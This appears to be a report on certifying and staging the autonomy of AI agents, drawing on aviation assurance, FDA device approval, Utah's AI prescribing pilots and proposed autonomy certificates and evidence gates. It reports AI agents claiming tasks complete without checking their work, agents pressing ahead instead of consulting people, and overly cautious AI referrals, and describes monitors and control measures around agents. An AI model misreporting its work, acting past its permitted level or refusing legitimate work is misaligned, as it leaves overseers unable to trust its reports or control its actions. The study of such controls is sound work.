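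For narrow systems, EASA proposes a substitute called learning assurance. Developers define the operational domain, show that the training data represent it, and test whether the model performs well on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. This is realistic for a sign detector because a sign is either there or not, and developers can list the distances, weather and lighting in which the network has to find it.

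A general-purpose language model is a much harder case. Its maker didn't train it for a particular task, so the training data had no operational domain to represent, and an airline that rents the model usually cannot inspect that data. The airline can write requirements for some parts of the agent's job, but customers can ask for anything, and no finite list covers every way the agent should or shouldn't help them.

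Zietsman suggests requiring the agent's written instructions, rather than the model, to be complete. The refund agent's instructions would have to define a correct refund and state what the agent may refuse, how somebody will check its work, and when the instructions expire, for example when the insurance terms change. Reviewing the instructions takes little effort and could catch gaps that would otherwise cause errors, but good instructions do not prove that the model follows them. Zietsman's evidence concerns only the documents, 37% of which fell below the quality threshold in a companion study. Zietsman is also promoting a framework for writing them.

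### A simple check around the model

The main reply to the specification problem is to accept that nobody can fully verify the model and to put a simple, thoroughly verified check between it and the world. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites an argument by Bloomfield and Rushby that if engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the rest of the system should compensate. One way is to add a strongly assured guard that checks the component's behavior as it runs. Similarly, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool used by an aviation organization may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

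In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such a system for simplified versions of a new collision-avoidance program. The full program chooses its advice from tables that would take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of this information in far less space, but it makes mistakes. The researchers compared the network's answer with the table's for every entry and saved the correct answer wherever the two differed. In flight, the system would first look for a saved answer and use the network only if there was none.

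In the best designs, the network gave the right answer for at least 97% of entries and a small table covered the rest, so the combined system matched the original on every entry. It was almost a thousand times smaller for horizontal maneuvers and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. This is strong evidence that a safe system can contain an unreliable network, although the guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the values between them. The tables for the real program are also up to 10,000 times larger.

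The method works because the original table is a complete specification. Engineers already knew the right answer for every situation it lists and needed the network only to compress the table. No such table exists for all the messages a customer might send an airline.

EASA's 2024 limit might also keep this design out of service for now. Aviation engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower assurance level if an independent part would contain its failure. EASA did not allow such reductions for the parts of an AI component, so adding a guard would probably not bring a network in a catastrophic function under the limit.

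The refund agent has no complete specification, but parts of its job do. The booking record shows whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, whether the airline cancelled the flight and whether the ticket is business class. The airline could write a short program that releases a refund only if at least one of these conditions holds, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and the money goes back to the original card. The program could also block any refund above $200 and stop all payments once they reach $5,000 in a day. The language model would read the customer's message and propose a refund, but it could not pay the refund unless it passed the program's checks.

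With this check in place, a misreading by the model could cost at most $5,000 a day. That is a level D loss on the airline's scale, so the agent could pay these refunds alone at L5. The airline would have to develop the program to level B, because the program now prevents a level B loss, but that is feasible for a page of ordinary code with written requirements.

Tan points out that a checking program can apply its formal rule perfectly even when the rule misses part of what people wanted. For example, if the programmer counted the 24 hours from the confirmation email instead of the booking, the check would reliably enforce the wrong policy.

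Tan also argues for choosing the type of assurance separately for each piece of work, and tried this on the structural analysis of part of a wing. An AI model wrote a program that generated the part's shape. Ordinary software ran 23 checks on the shape before allowing it into the analysis, and it passed them all at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favorable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so the workflow referred the question to an engineer. This shows that a workflow can withhold a pass when it lacks sufficient evidence. Since the only design checked passed, the trial provides little evidence of how well the 23 checks catch bad designs.

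The airline would need a similar division for the customer who is ill and wants a refund. The check can confirm that she has travel insurance, but whether it covers her illness depends on the terms and on what she has written. If a reliable rule could settle that question, the airline would have little need for a language model to answer it. Until somebody finds another way to verify the agent's reading of such claims, the claims should stay at L2, with an employee deciding whether the illness is covered.

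## Medical device approval and the view that use should widen in stages

The airline could leave illness claims to its employees indefinitely, or it could let the agent handle a few under supervision and widen its role if the results are good. Medical device regulators take the second approach, staged approval, because engineers cannot tell from a specification how patients will respond to an implant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence a device needs at each stage.

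### Three classes and three routes to market

The FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes according to its risk.

| Class | Risk | Examples | Usual requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Bandages, tongue depressors | Registration; most need no application |
| II | Moderate | Infusion pumps, most AI that reads scans | 510(k) clearance or a De Novo request |
| III | High | Pacemakers, artificial heart valves | Premarket approval |

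The three routes ask for different kinds of evidence:

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most applicants run no new clinical trial.
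- **De Novo** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and nothing suitable to compare it with. The maker has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective under the controls that the FDA sets for it. Later makers can then use it as the comparison in their own 510(k) applications.
- **Premarket approval** requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials.

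Each permission covers an intended use, the purpose for which the maker sells the device. The label also states which patients and conditions the device is for. A company with clearance for software that finds wrist fractures in adults cannot sell it to find tumors in children. This limits deployment scope much as an operational domain does, but it mostly binds the seller, since doctors may generally use a device for purposes that its label doesn't mention.

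That would be a serious gap for AI agents. Suppose a software company was allowed to sell a refund agent only for flights that the airline had cancelled. An airline could buy the agent and use it for illness claims as well, without the seller breaking any rule. To close the gap, the limit would also have to apply to the company that deploys the agent.

### From a few patients to a pivotal trial

To gather clinical evidence, a maker has to use an unapproved device on patients. The FDA allows this through an investigational device exemption. If the study could seriously harm participants, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve it first.

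An early feasibility study usually starts with fewer than ten patients, while engineers may still be changing the device's design. Before it begins, the maker needs laboratory and often animal tests that suggest the risk is reasonable. A larger feasibility study then tests a nearly final design. Its results help the maker plan a pivotal trial, which has enough patients to test a claim about safety and effectiveness that the maker stated in advance. The FDA can also let a study begin with some of its patients while the maker answers remaining questions.

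Oversight continues after a device goes on sale. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can order further studies. If a device turns out to be defective, the maker may have to correct it or take it off the market, and both count as recalls.

IDx-DR is an AI system that gained a good deal of autonomy through this process. It examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and indicates to a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient, without any eye specialist reading the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) describe its main trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. The system had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the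 others. It detected 87% and correctly cleared 91%, judged against the findings of an independent center that specializes in reading such images. In 2018 the FDA authorized it through the De Novo route for use with a particular camera in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease.

This is about as clear an example of a maturity gate as there is. The developers set the passing scores before the trial, outsiders determined the correct answers, and the approved use matched the conditions tested. A clear gate was easier to set because the system had only one question to answer.

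### Changing a device without a new application

A maker normally needs to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for AI developers, who may want to retrain a model every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application.

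The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices divides a plan for changing a device into three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

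An airline could write such a plan for replacing the language model in its refund agent. The plan's description of modifications would allow a newer model from the same supplier, with the same tools, spending limits and autonomy level, but not new types of claim or any increase in the $200 limit.

For the protocol, the airline might set aside 1,000 past claims, including 200 from days of mass cancellations, and have two employees settle the correct answer to each. Nobody could use these claims to improve the agent's instructions. Suppose the current model gets 12 wrong, including three from the cancellation days. The airline could require the new model to make no more mistakes than that, either overall or on the cancellation days. A model that made seven mistakes, five of them on the cancellation days, would fail despite making fewer mistakes overall. A model that passed would first work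 alongside the old one without paying anyone, then handle a tenth of live claims. The airline would go back to the old model if errors rose above a stated rate.

The impact assessment would consider what the test might miss. The new model might be better at reading insurance terms but easier to fool with an invented illness, or it might word its refusals so badly that customers gave up on valid claims. The airline would have to add tests for these problems or explain why its existing checks were enough. It would also need the supplier to keep the old model available so that it could switch back.

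It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a plan like this for a medical agent. The agency wants changes that the maker can specify and verify, and replacing a general-purpose model alters far more than retraining a scan reader on more scans. A plan also would not normally cover a move from L4 to L5, because removing the person who approves each action would probably change the intended use. The airline would still benefit from making the two kinds of change at different times. If it replaced the model and removed the employee in the same week, it would have no record of the new model working under supervision.

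### Utah's acne pilot

The closest existing case of staged autonomy for an AI agent is in Utah, where a state office can temporarily exempt a company from certain state rules. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues patients' first prescriptions for acne.

An adult patient verifies her identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It does not offer oral drugs or cover severe acne.

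The pilot's legal terms limit its scope much as an intended use limits a medical device's. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla cannot use the waiver for any service outside its proposal, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. Nolla also cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs.

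Nolla described three stages, which ABC News set out in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
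3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a human.

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ABC News reports that physicians will do them at least weekly in the second stage and check a 10% sample each month in the third, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval. If the physician counts as the user, the system works at L4 in the first stage and L5 afterwards. The first move therefore matters more, because from then on a physician can discover a bad prescription only after the patient has it. The second move reduces how much physicians check but doesn't change what the system is allowed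 to do.

A hundred patients are enough to reveal a common fault, such as choosing an unsuitable cream for one person in ten, but not to reliably reveal rare harm. If the treatment seriously injured one patient in 100, more than a third of groups this size would include no injury. Four weeks is also too short to show whether patients get better, since acne creams often take two or three months to work. The 95% target may not be very demanding either. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so the system could do slightly worse than before and still pass. The pilot would at least test Nolla's figure under the state's supervision.

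### The earlier renewal pilot

Results are available from an older Utah pilot, which began in January 2026. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the label, looks up the latest prescription in a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent health changes. It then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the request to a physician.

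The table compares the two pilots, using ABC News's account of Nolla's stages and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne creams and similar drugs | Renewals of 192 listed drugs |
| Physicians approve before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
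| Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | Sample, plus side effects and cases passed to a human | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Required agreement with physicians | 95% | Measured, but with no stated pass mark |

Doctronic's pilot covers more patients before checks become occasional, but its conditions for moving to the next phase are weaker. Its proposal lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but not what result would keep the pilot in the first phase. It also uses the same phases for every drug, including vitamin E, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. An aviation engineer would want more evidence for apixaban and flecainide than for vitamin E.

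Doctronic's initial evidence came from a different task. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI and the clinician chose the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and had matching treatment plans in 99.2%. The study suggests broad medical competence, but it didn't test whether the AI would notice that a patient who has taken a drug for years should stop taking it.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the state's published results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information about the other six, such as a laboratory result. They thought roughly nine of the 28 referrals were too cautious.

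Physicians accepted 91% of the renewals that Doctronic recommended. The Fierce Healthcare article *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first reviewer or a second one accepted it. Second reviewers looked at the cases that the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the score. By Nolla's standard of 95%, Doctronic would fail on the first figure and pass on the second, so a regulator that sets a pass mark also needs to define agreement and decide who judges it. A third Utah pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000.

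The judges in these results were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. They worked from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The sample was also small. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities. A physician had to authorize every renewal, so these results, like the refund agent's year at L4, reflect the AI and its reviewers together.

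According to the available reports, the pilot has not yet passed its first gate. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after launch. Slow enrollment would explain this as well as official caution would.

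The later phases are less secure. Fierce Healthcare says physicians check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every case. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz also told the outlet that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some referrals too cautious. That may well help patients, but the 91% figure describes the system before tuning. A change control plan would state in advance how far Doctronic could loosen the AI and which tests it would have to repeat. In a commentary on the pilot, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, similarly warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

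Many doctors objected to the pilot's design from the start. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asking the state to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. This is a fair defense of that phase, but the board objected mainly to automatic renewal, which comes later. The state has since formed a working group with the board. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticizes Utah's approach as a regulatory model. Rather than separate agreements with each company, he argues for common standards that medical AI would have to meet before practicing, much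 as doctors do.

### Likeness, recalls and generative AI

Utah adopted the stages of device regulation without the federal review that usually comes with them. A state cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot.

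Full federal review might not have required much more evidence. Nearly all the AI devices that the FDA has authorized came through the 510(k) route, usually without a new clinical trial. A chain of comparisons can also lead a long way from the original evidence. A regulator might clear a refund agent because it resembles an older program with fixed rules, then clear an agent that reads insurance terms because it resembles the refund agent. Each step might look small, yet nobody would have tested whether the second agent reads the terms correctly. A strict reviewer could stop the chain, because the FDA can refuse such a step if the new technology raises different safety questions, and it can demand clinical data.

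Recalls give some idea of how well the system works for AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults missed by the evidence used to authorize the devices. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

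These figures are only limited evidence against staged approval. Most AI devices are recent, so many have had time only for early recalls. Trials are rare among all AI devices, so their absence among the recalled ones does not prove that trials would have prevented the faults. A recall can also be a minor software correction. Defenders of staged approval can add that recalls are part of the design, since the system relies on surveillance to find what small studies miss. That reply works only if someone is looking for faults and can withdraw the product in time. The airline could switch off its agent within seconds, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

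Agents built on language models also do not fit neatly into the FDA's categories. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software and said it did not intend to enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Both rules depend on a professional making the decision, so they give little support to an agent that prescribes by itself. The 2016 exclusion also does not cover software that analyzes medical images, and Nolla's agent analyzes photographs of the patient's face.

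The FDA has moved more cautiously on generative AI that treats patients directly. In November 2025 it asked outside advisers how it should assess chatbots that provide mental health treatment, a use for which it had not yet authorized any generative AI device. The range of possible conversations is too wide to test in full, a problem that aviation regulators also face with language models. A narrow intended use reduces the problem, and one way to narrow it is a fixed list of treatments like Nolla's. The system may still misjudge a patient's skin, but it cannot prescribe a drug outside the list.

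An airline that copied the stricter parts of device regulation would treat illness claims as a new use, no matter how well its agent had handled other refunds. It would also have someone outside the team that built the agent settle the disputed cases.

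## Proposals for certificates and evidence gates made for agents

Engineers and regulators designed readiness levels, assurance levels and staged approval for products that change slowly. But an airline can give its refund agent a new model or tool in an afternoon, and either may change when the agent asks for help. Some researchers have therefore proposed schemes for agents. In some, an outside body certifies how much autonomy an agent may have, while in others the company that deploys the agent raises or lowers the agent's autonomy based on the company's own evidence.

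### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, digital documents stating the highest level, from L1 to L5, at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers one combination of model, instructions and tools in one setting. The developer stores it with the agent's other details, where other developers and agents can read it.

To get a certificate, the developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". The case is modeled on a safety case, but the developer uses it to argue that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. For a refund agent at L4, the developer might claim that the agent never pays more than $200 without approval. The evidence could include trial conversations in which a customer insists that an employee has already given approval. The certifier then runs its own private tests.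 If the agent pays $250 without asking, the certifier refuses the certificate, and the developer has to change the agent or the case.

A change to the model, tools or setting can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should ask first. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, although the certifier could review a minor update more quickly.

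Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help developers combine agents. In a team of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

### Finding the level by adding help

To help developers decide which autonomy level to claim for an agent, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent is available to help. The testers set a passing score and look for the least help the agent needs to reach it. Most benchmarks don't help with this decision because they measure how often an agent succeeds alone.

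Suppose the airline tests its agent on 200 old claims and requires 95% correct decisions:

1. The agent works alone. A score of 95% would make it L5, but it gets 88%.
2. An employee may now approve or reject what the agent proposes, as she would at L4. She stops some invalid refunds, and the score rises to 93%.
3. She may also answer questions and give advice, as at L3. Once she has explained which illnesses the insurer accepts, the agent reaches 97%, so the testers rate it L3.

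If the agent had failed again, the employee would have shared the work in the next round (L2) and directed every step in the last (L1). She keeps a log of what she does, which the testers use to classify the agent. Running all five rounds is expensive, so the testers can start at the level they expect the agent to reach and move up or down.

The passing score is the same in every round. An airline might reasonably want a higher one when no employee is there to notice mistakes, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reliability requirements that rise with autonomy.

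A more serious difficulty is that an agent can fail the first round either by waiting for an answer that never comes or by carrying on and paying invalid claims. Both kinds of agent could be rated L3, but only the kind that waits can be relied on to consult anyone in real use. The certificate is supposed to guarantee that an agent will ask for the help it needs, but the score only shows how much help that is, so the private tests would have to check separately whether the agent asks.

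### What a certificate leaves out

Feng and colleagues say that an autonomy case demonstrates an agent's level of autonomy, not its safety. An L2 agent could still give a nurse dangerous advice that she follows. In the rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*), the certifier checks that the agent stays at or below autonomy level *a*, but someone else has to establish its maturity, *m*, and the harm it could do, *h*. The certificate can form part of a safety argument. For instance, an agent's reliably consulting its user before acting is one reason to expect fewer disasters in a high-stakes setting.

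A single level for the whole agent also suits the airline poorly, since it might want lookups at L5 and refunds at L2. An L5 certificate would be too permissive for refunds, but with an L2 certificate employees would have to help with every lookup. The certifier could issue a certificate for each task, though this would require more tests and renewals.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a "Trust Certificate" that would include test results as well as a level. An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a senior person's permission, and one that passes less than 80% may not be deployed. Any change to the agent's code, its model or the rulebook behind the tests voids the certificate.

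They describe a Vietnamese bank's agent for checking new customers, which they ran without letting it make real decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Catching such a fault before launch is a good reason to have a gate.

Their main experiment suggests that the tests are not yet good enough. They compared four ways of having a language model write test scenarios, and checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements. The best method covered 48% of the requirements, although the proposed certificate requires 95%. It also caught only 40% of the faults the researchers had planted in agents, fewer than any of the other three methods. No agent in the pilot reached the upper pass mark. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, which makes these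 unfavorable results more credible.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) argues that an agent should have to meet every hard requirement separately, so that a high total cannot make up for one failure. An agent with a reliable pass rate of 95% could still have a serious problem if the 5% it failed were all sanctions checks. Under this rule, an airline could reject any agent that tries to send a refund to a stranger's card, however well it handles everything else.

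### Gates inside the company

A company that uses an agent sees how it performs every day, so it can adjust the agent's autonomy faster than an outside certifier could. Three schemes are written for such companies. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) covers business agents in general, *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) covers coding agents, and *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that map disasters from satellite images.

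| | CAGE-1 | Soei | Crisis-mapping protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0 to 4, from experimental to assured | 0 to 4, from suggesting code to unattended delivery | Feng and colleagues' L1 to L5 |
| Evidence for more autonomy | Scores for 12 aspects of control | Independent checks of the agent's finished work | Five stages, from benchmark to limited independent use |
| Response to worse results | Review and restriction | Automatic demotion | Demotion |
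| Tried so far | Invented cases | Measurements from one developer's work | Analysis of published benchmarks |

CAGE-1's lowest level is for experimental agents, which stay in a test environment. An "assisted" agent may find and summarize information, and a "supervised" agent may prepare actions for a person to approve. A "controlled" agent takes limited actions itself, and an "assured" agent runs approved workflows while keeping records that let an auditor replay its decisions. CAGE-1's level numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues. A supervised agent is level 2 in CAGE-1, but its user is an approver, as at Feng and colleagues' L4.

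The company scores 12 aspects of control, such as authority, memory and tool safety. A score of 0 means nobody manages the risk. A 3 means software enforces the rule while the agent runs, and a 4 means the company can also prove that the rule was enforced. An agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk aspect before real use. Sure would require more evidence for an agent that can start refunds than for one that summarizes public help pages.

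In one of Sure's examples, an agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval for payments above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the software must hold it. The evaluator then adds the approval and repeats the request to check that the payment goes through. This is a good test of the spending control, but an agent could pass it and still propose paying the wrong supplier. The example and its improved scores are invented, and Sure does not present the framework as a product certification.

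Khan and Kumar K S of Intel began by measuring how often a coding agent's work gets checked. Their program searches the agent's logs for a check after the last edit, such as running the changed code. They applied it to 45 sessions by one developer between April and October 2026. They estimated that 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without a check. The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing, and 58% of these had no check between the edit and the mark.

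Their gates use these measures. An agent may hand back code without approval of each step only if it has verified every claim of completion or flagged the claim as unverified. Running several agents that build on each other's work would require at least 95% of claims to be verified, compared with 42% in the sample. The company would demote an agent automatically if a measure no longer met its threshold, for example because a new model left more work unchecked.

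The gap between 42% and 95% suggests this gate would hold back real agents. But the program records only that a check ran, so even a failed test counts as verification. It also misses any testing the developer did outside the agent. Khan and Kumar K S have built the measuring program but not the software that would enforce the gates, and they describe the targets as proposals.

Angelidis and colleagues deal with the first hours after a disaster, when a confident but wrong map could send rescuers to the wrong place. An agent therefore has to give the same correct answer repeatedly, and decline to answer when the images don't contain the information needed, for instance because clouds cover the area. Of the 12 benchmark studies of mapping agents they examined, only one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable questions, and none measured whether the agents' confidence matched their accuracy.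 In one benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected 17% of the impossible ones, while another model rejected 90%.

They concluded that the evidence supports only L1 and L2, and that no agent had formally passed even the first of their five gates. That gate requires results for both repeated runs and unanswerable questions, and no benchmark reported both, so no agent could be judged against it. Newer models would probably score higher on the old tests, but that would not supply the missing evidence.

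### Taking the refund agent from L2 to L4

The crisis-mapping protocol is the easiest of the three to apply to the airline, because it uses the same five levels. Suppose the airline's illness claims are at L2, with an employee deciding whether the illness is covered. The protocol sets the order of the stages and the kind of evidence each requires, but leaves the thresholds to the user, so the numbers below are ones the airline might choose.

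| Gate | What the airline does | Evidence needed to pass | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs the agent five times on each of 300 invented claims, 60 of which lack the facts needed for a decision | All five answers correct on 90% of the decidable claims; declines 95% of the others | L2 |
| Replay | Gives the agent 1,000 closed claims without the employees' decisions | Disagrees with those decisions no more often than the airline's auditors do; the policy terms it cites support its answers | L3 |
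| Shadow | Has the agent judge live claims for three months without paying anyone, while employees decide without seeing its answers | 97% agreement on at least 400 claims, including some from a mass cancellation | L4 |

Running each claim five times makes the benchmark harder than it looks. An agent that is right 95% of the time on a single run may get all five runs right on as few as 77% of claims (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). That share is higher if its mistakes are concentrated in a few claims that it always gets wrong, and such mistakes are also easier to find and fix.

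The replay costs little and endangers nobody, but an agent could pass by repeating the employees' mistakes. The airline should first have someone outside the refund team review a sample of the old decisions.

In the shadow stage, the number of claims matters as much as the pass mark. An agent whose true rate of agreement is 95% would reach 97% by luck about one time in four if the airline tested it on 100 claims. With 400 claims, the chance is less than one in 20.

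In the protocol's fourth stage, while the agent is at L4, the airline would track how often employees reject or correct the agent's proposals. Only a low rate over a set period would justify letting the agent do some low-consequence tasks alone.

The airline should also decide in advance when the agent would lose its new level. Each month, employees could judge 100 claims without seeing the agent's answers. If agreement fell below 93%, the agent would return to L3. An agent that still agreed with employees 97% of the time would fall below 93% by chance about one month in a hundred. The agent would return to L2 and repeat the gates if the supplier replaced its model or if it proposed sending money to a stranger's card.

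### Rules for moving up and down

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, write the promotion rule as a formula and apply it to each of an agent's skills separately, so an agent could gain autonomy over lookups without gaining any over refunds. Let *ρ* be the share of a batch of outputs that a person had to correct. Promotion requires that

*ρ*ₜ < *ρ*ₜ₋₃ and *ρ*ₜ ≤ *τ*

where *t* is the current batch and *τ* is the highest acceptable rate. If the company has a validated way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass that test. A person then has to authorize the promotion. Demotion needs no authorization and follows automatically when corrections exceed a limit.

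The first condition is a mistake, because the limit on errors would be enough without it. Suppose *τ* is 3%. An agent whose correction rates over four batches are 6%, 4%, 3% and 2% can be promoted, but one with a steady 2% cannot, because it has not improved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that corrections may also be rare because the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting occasional errors to check. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison to test how to measure and restore the quality of an agent's answers, but it did not test the promotion rule.

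*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also allows demotion to be faster than promotion, and suggests waiting periods to keep an agent from being repeatedly promoted and demoted. It adds that evidence that an agent analyzes well does not justify letting it act autonomously. A refund agent that reads insurance terms well might still pay the same claim twice when the payment system is slow to respond.

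Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that good performance should widen an agent's authority only up to a ceiling that performance cannot raise, partly because the agent may have produced some of the evidence itself. Under this rule, the airline's $5,000 daily cap on unsupervised refunds would stay in place even after a perfect year, unless someone with the authority to change it deliberately did so.

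The choice of thresholds remains the weakest part of these schemes. Angelidis and colleagues leave it to the emergency service, while Tuan and Sanyal say their 95% and 80% thresholds are illustrative and not calibrated against real incidents. Some freedom is sensible, since a wrong flood map can kill people while a wrong refund usually costs a few hundred dollars. But an airline that wants to deploy its agent quickly could choose a threshold the agent already meets and still claim to have an evidence gate. Agent schemes could limit this freedom by setting minimum thresholds according to the possible harm, as aviation does.

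### What AI companies do with their own agents

AI companies already let users choose how much their agents do alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. Claude Code blocks an action if Anthropic's server is supposed to review it but returns no verdict.

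Claude Code's default has moved quickly toward more autonomy. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, Claude Code asked before every file edit and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made auto mode available to all users in July. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that in current versions, most sessions that a person starts in a terminal or the VS Code editor begin in auto mode.

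Anthropic released auto mode in stages, and some of its restrictions resemble a maturity gate. Auto mode does not work with certain older models, organizations can disable it, and Anthropic can switch it off remotely. However, eligibility depends on the customer's plan, organization, provider and model, not on how well the agent has worked on the customer's own code. A user can even switch to auto mode from the menu for approving a single command. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations, which leaves the user to judge whether the agent is ready.

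OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages, from training to public use. During research, the company contains a model in isolated environments. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When the company releases it to the public, it adds further protections against misuse and misalignment.

OpenAI also wants to require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. The formal assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* cover catastrophic and systemic risks, not how well an agent does a particular job.

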